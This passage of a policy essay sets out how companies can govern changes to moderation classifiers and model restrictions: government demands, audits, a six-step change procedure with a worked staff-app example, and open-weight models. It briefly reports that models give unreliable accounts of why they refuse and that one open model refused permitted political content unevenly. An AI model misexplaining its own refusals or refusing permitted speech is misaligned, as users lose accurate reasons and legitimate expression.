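The requirement about uncertainty may be the most useful for political speech, because it would let a developer recognise disputed posts from the score alone and decide to keep them.

Some of the requirements conflict with privacy. A tool that has information about a post's author can distinguish an insult from a reclaimed slur, and publishing details about labellers helps auditors trace a bias. Both require collecting more personal data, which Hartmann and colleagues count as one of the two main obstacles. If the tool accepts "union representative" as a fact about the speaker, an employer could use the same data to search for union representatives.

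The other obstacle is money, because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. They cite precedents for parts of this work. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for testing language models, gives every test a version number that contributors must raise after any change that prevents comparison with earlier results. When Meta gave up Dynabench, a testing platform, in 2022, it handed the project to MLCommons. Google is closing Perspective without a similar transfer.

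These requirements are much better at exposing a bad definition than at preventing one. A classifier could have a fixed version, published data and excellent accuracy in every language, and still have a written policy that forbids criticism of ministers. Only the requirement to involve affected communities directly addresses what the definition says. Hartmann and colleagues accept that their list mostly reflects researchers' priorities and that affected communities should test it.

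### Government demands and outside checks

Companies may also change a label because a government asked them to. The Oversight Board wants developers to disclose and explain how they respond to requests that affect a model's answers, from training through public use. It also wants them to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human-rights law. When the law, a company rule or government pressure affects an answer, the Board says the user should get a notice identifying the restriction and the country it comes from. It also wants companies that build products on the model to get standard documentation of its restrictions.

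Google publishes figures on government requests to remove content, and in 2024 Meta began telling users when a government request led to a removal. Social media platforms can also limit a block to the country whose law forbids the post. A language model developer could do the same with a separate filter for each country, but a refusal trained into the model itself applies in every country where that model is used.

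Notices work only if the company knows why an answer changed. If a model learned from the web to avoid criticising the Thai king, the company has no request to disclose. The Board therefore also wants developers to look for restrictions that a model picked up unintentionally. Because models give unreliable reasons for their refusals, the notice should come from the software that applied the rule, never from the chatbot's explanation.

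Some companies promise to check government demands before complying. Microsoft's *Achieving our mission* commits the company to verifying that demands to remove content are valid, binding and otherwise consistent with the rule of law. This helps when an official complains but has no legal power to order a removal. It is less clear what Microsoft would do about a properly enacted law that violates freedom of expression, so the Board's call for a separate policy matters.

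Ball and Hackemann want developers to open their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They suggest extending the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act. For developers not covered by such laws, they call for standard tests of suppression and political bias that can be run without the company's help. The tests should cover many countries and measure authoritarian leanings as well as left-right ones.

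Ball and Hackemann's other remedy is competition between models. No newspaper is perfectly neutral, but readers who can compare several are harder to mislead, and they expect the same of people who use language models. This works for someone who can choose a chatbot and has reason to suspect the first one they tried, but not for a worker whose employer has chosen the filter on the staff app.

### A procedure for changing a label

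Companies can combine these ideas in a procedure with six steps.

1. **State the purpose.** Whoever proposes the change describes the harm, gives real examples and explains why the current definition misses them.
2. **Give the definition a version number.** The version should cover the wording, the labelled examples, the model and the threshold, because a change to any of them can change what the classifier flags.
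3. **Name the approver.** One identifiable person signs the change, and it shouldn't be someone who benefits from silencing the speech in question.
4. **Test it on political and labour speech before release.** The company sets the pass mark before seeing the results.
5. **Publish a change log.** This gives the old and new wording, the reason, the approver, the test results and any government request.
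6. **Give notice and allow appeals.** People whose messages the filter blocks see which rule and version it applied, and somebody outside the approver's team reviews their appeals.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its Model Spec, a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, and the company publishes it. OpenAI believes published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. A broad group is likely to notice more problems than one person would, but it is harder to hold responsible. The company writes the document up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and training can lag behind, so a change log should record when the model changed as well as when the text did.

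For example, suppose a bus company uses a guard model to screen messages on its staff app. Version 3 of the company's harassment rule covers threats, slurs and repeated abuse of a named colleague. After a week of arguments about Sunday shifts, the personnel director proposes version 4, which would add "divisive workplace talk".

The director says the change is meant to stop bullying and attaches five messages. Three abuse a named driver, which version 3 already forbids. The other two urge colleagues to refuse Sunday shifts. An attentive reviewer could notice those two and stop the change, but a more careful director would have left them out.

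Next, two labellers apply the draft wording to the same 50 messages and disagree about 19 of them, mostly because neither knows whether a petition counts as divisive. That is a good reason to send the draft back. The director also negotiates with the union, so someone else has to approve the change. Another manager may have much the same interests, so a committee that includes a staff representative would be a better check.

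If the proposal survives this far, the company runs the test.

| Test messages | Flagged by version 3 | Flagged by version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that harass a colleague | 44 | 45 |
| 100 about pay, shifts or the union, none abusive | 2 | 41 |
| 100 equally heated ones about football, none abusive | 2 | 6 |

Version 4 catches one more case of harassment and wrongly flags 39 more messages about work. The football messages show that heated language explains little of the increase. If the company had decided beforehand to reject any version with a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the two harmless groups, version 4 would have failed, with a gap of 35. This step is the most likely to catch the change, because it doesn't depend on the director's honesty. But it works only if somebody has put labour messages in the test, since version 4 would have looked like a slight improvement on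 slurs and small talk alone.

If the company releases version 4 anyway, the change log will contain the new wording and a failed test, and in the United States the union could use both as evidence in a charge to the Labor Board. A driver whose message "Let's all refuse Sundays until they fix the rota" is blocked gets a notice naming the rule and can appeal. The company should also count appeals by subject, because one blocked message may look like a glitch, but 30 of 40 appeals about the rota would be hard to dismiss. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that democratic control of AI requires a way for the public to raise problems collectively after release.

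These steps take time, and a company may need to block a new slur the same day it appears. The company could let urgent changes take effect immediately but have them expire after two weeks unless they pass the remaining steps.

### When the owner or the state wants the change

The procedure works best against carelessness and against managers who have to answer to somebody. But an owner can appoint a friendly approver, make up a purpose, ignore the test and decide the appeals. OpenAI has promised that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise, but OpenAI wrote it and could withdraw it.

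The useful safeguards against an owner are those the owner doesn't control. Outsiders can save copies of the change log and repeat the tests, customers can move to a competitor, and courts can enforce labour or consumer law. Employees can also object, as staff did to Facebook's "unionize" example.

A state can defeat more of these safeguards. It can order a company to keep a demand secret, which leaves the change log incomplete, and it can impose the same rule on every licensed supplier, so switching to a competitor doesn't avoid it. Its courts may refuse to help. Audits can even help the state censor, because an inspector with access to the labelling rules, as in China, can check that a company is censoring enough. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out what to do when the state is the malicious actor. Researchers abroad can still test and document what a model suppresses,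 but they can't make a government restore it.

Open weights, which anyone can download, weaken the control that owners and states have over a model. People can keep an old version that nobody can alter remotely, and researchers can run two versions side by side, which they could never do with Perspective. Users can also remove the company's outside filters or train away some of the refusals. But a downloaded model may still be restrictive. Llama 4 Maverick has open weights, yet in the Oversight Board's test it refused 30% of the flyers and poems about restrictive places and none of those about permissive ones.

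Open weights also let an employer or a ministry enforce a policy against strike talk where the developer can't see it. The developer can't recall their copy of the model or make them install a correction, and its change log and appeals process don't cover what others do with the model. Any legal duty to give notice and hear appeals must therefore apply to whoever deploys the model, just as American labour law already applies to employers whatever software they use.
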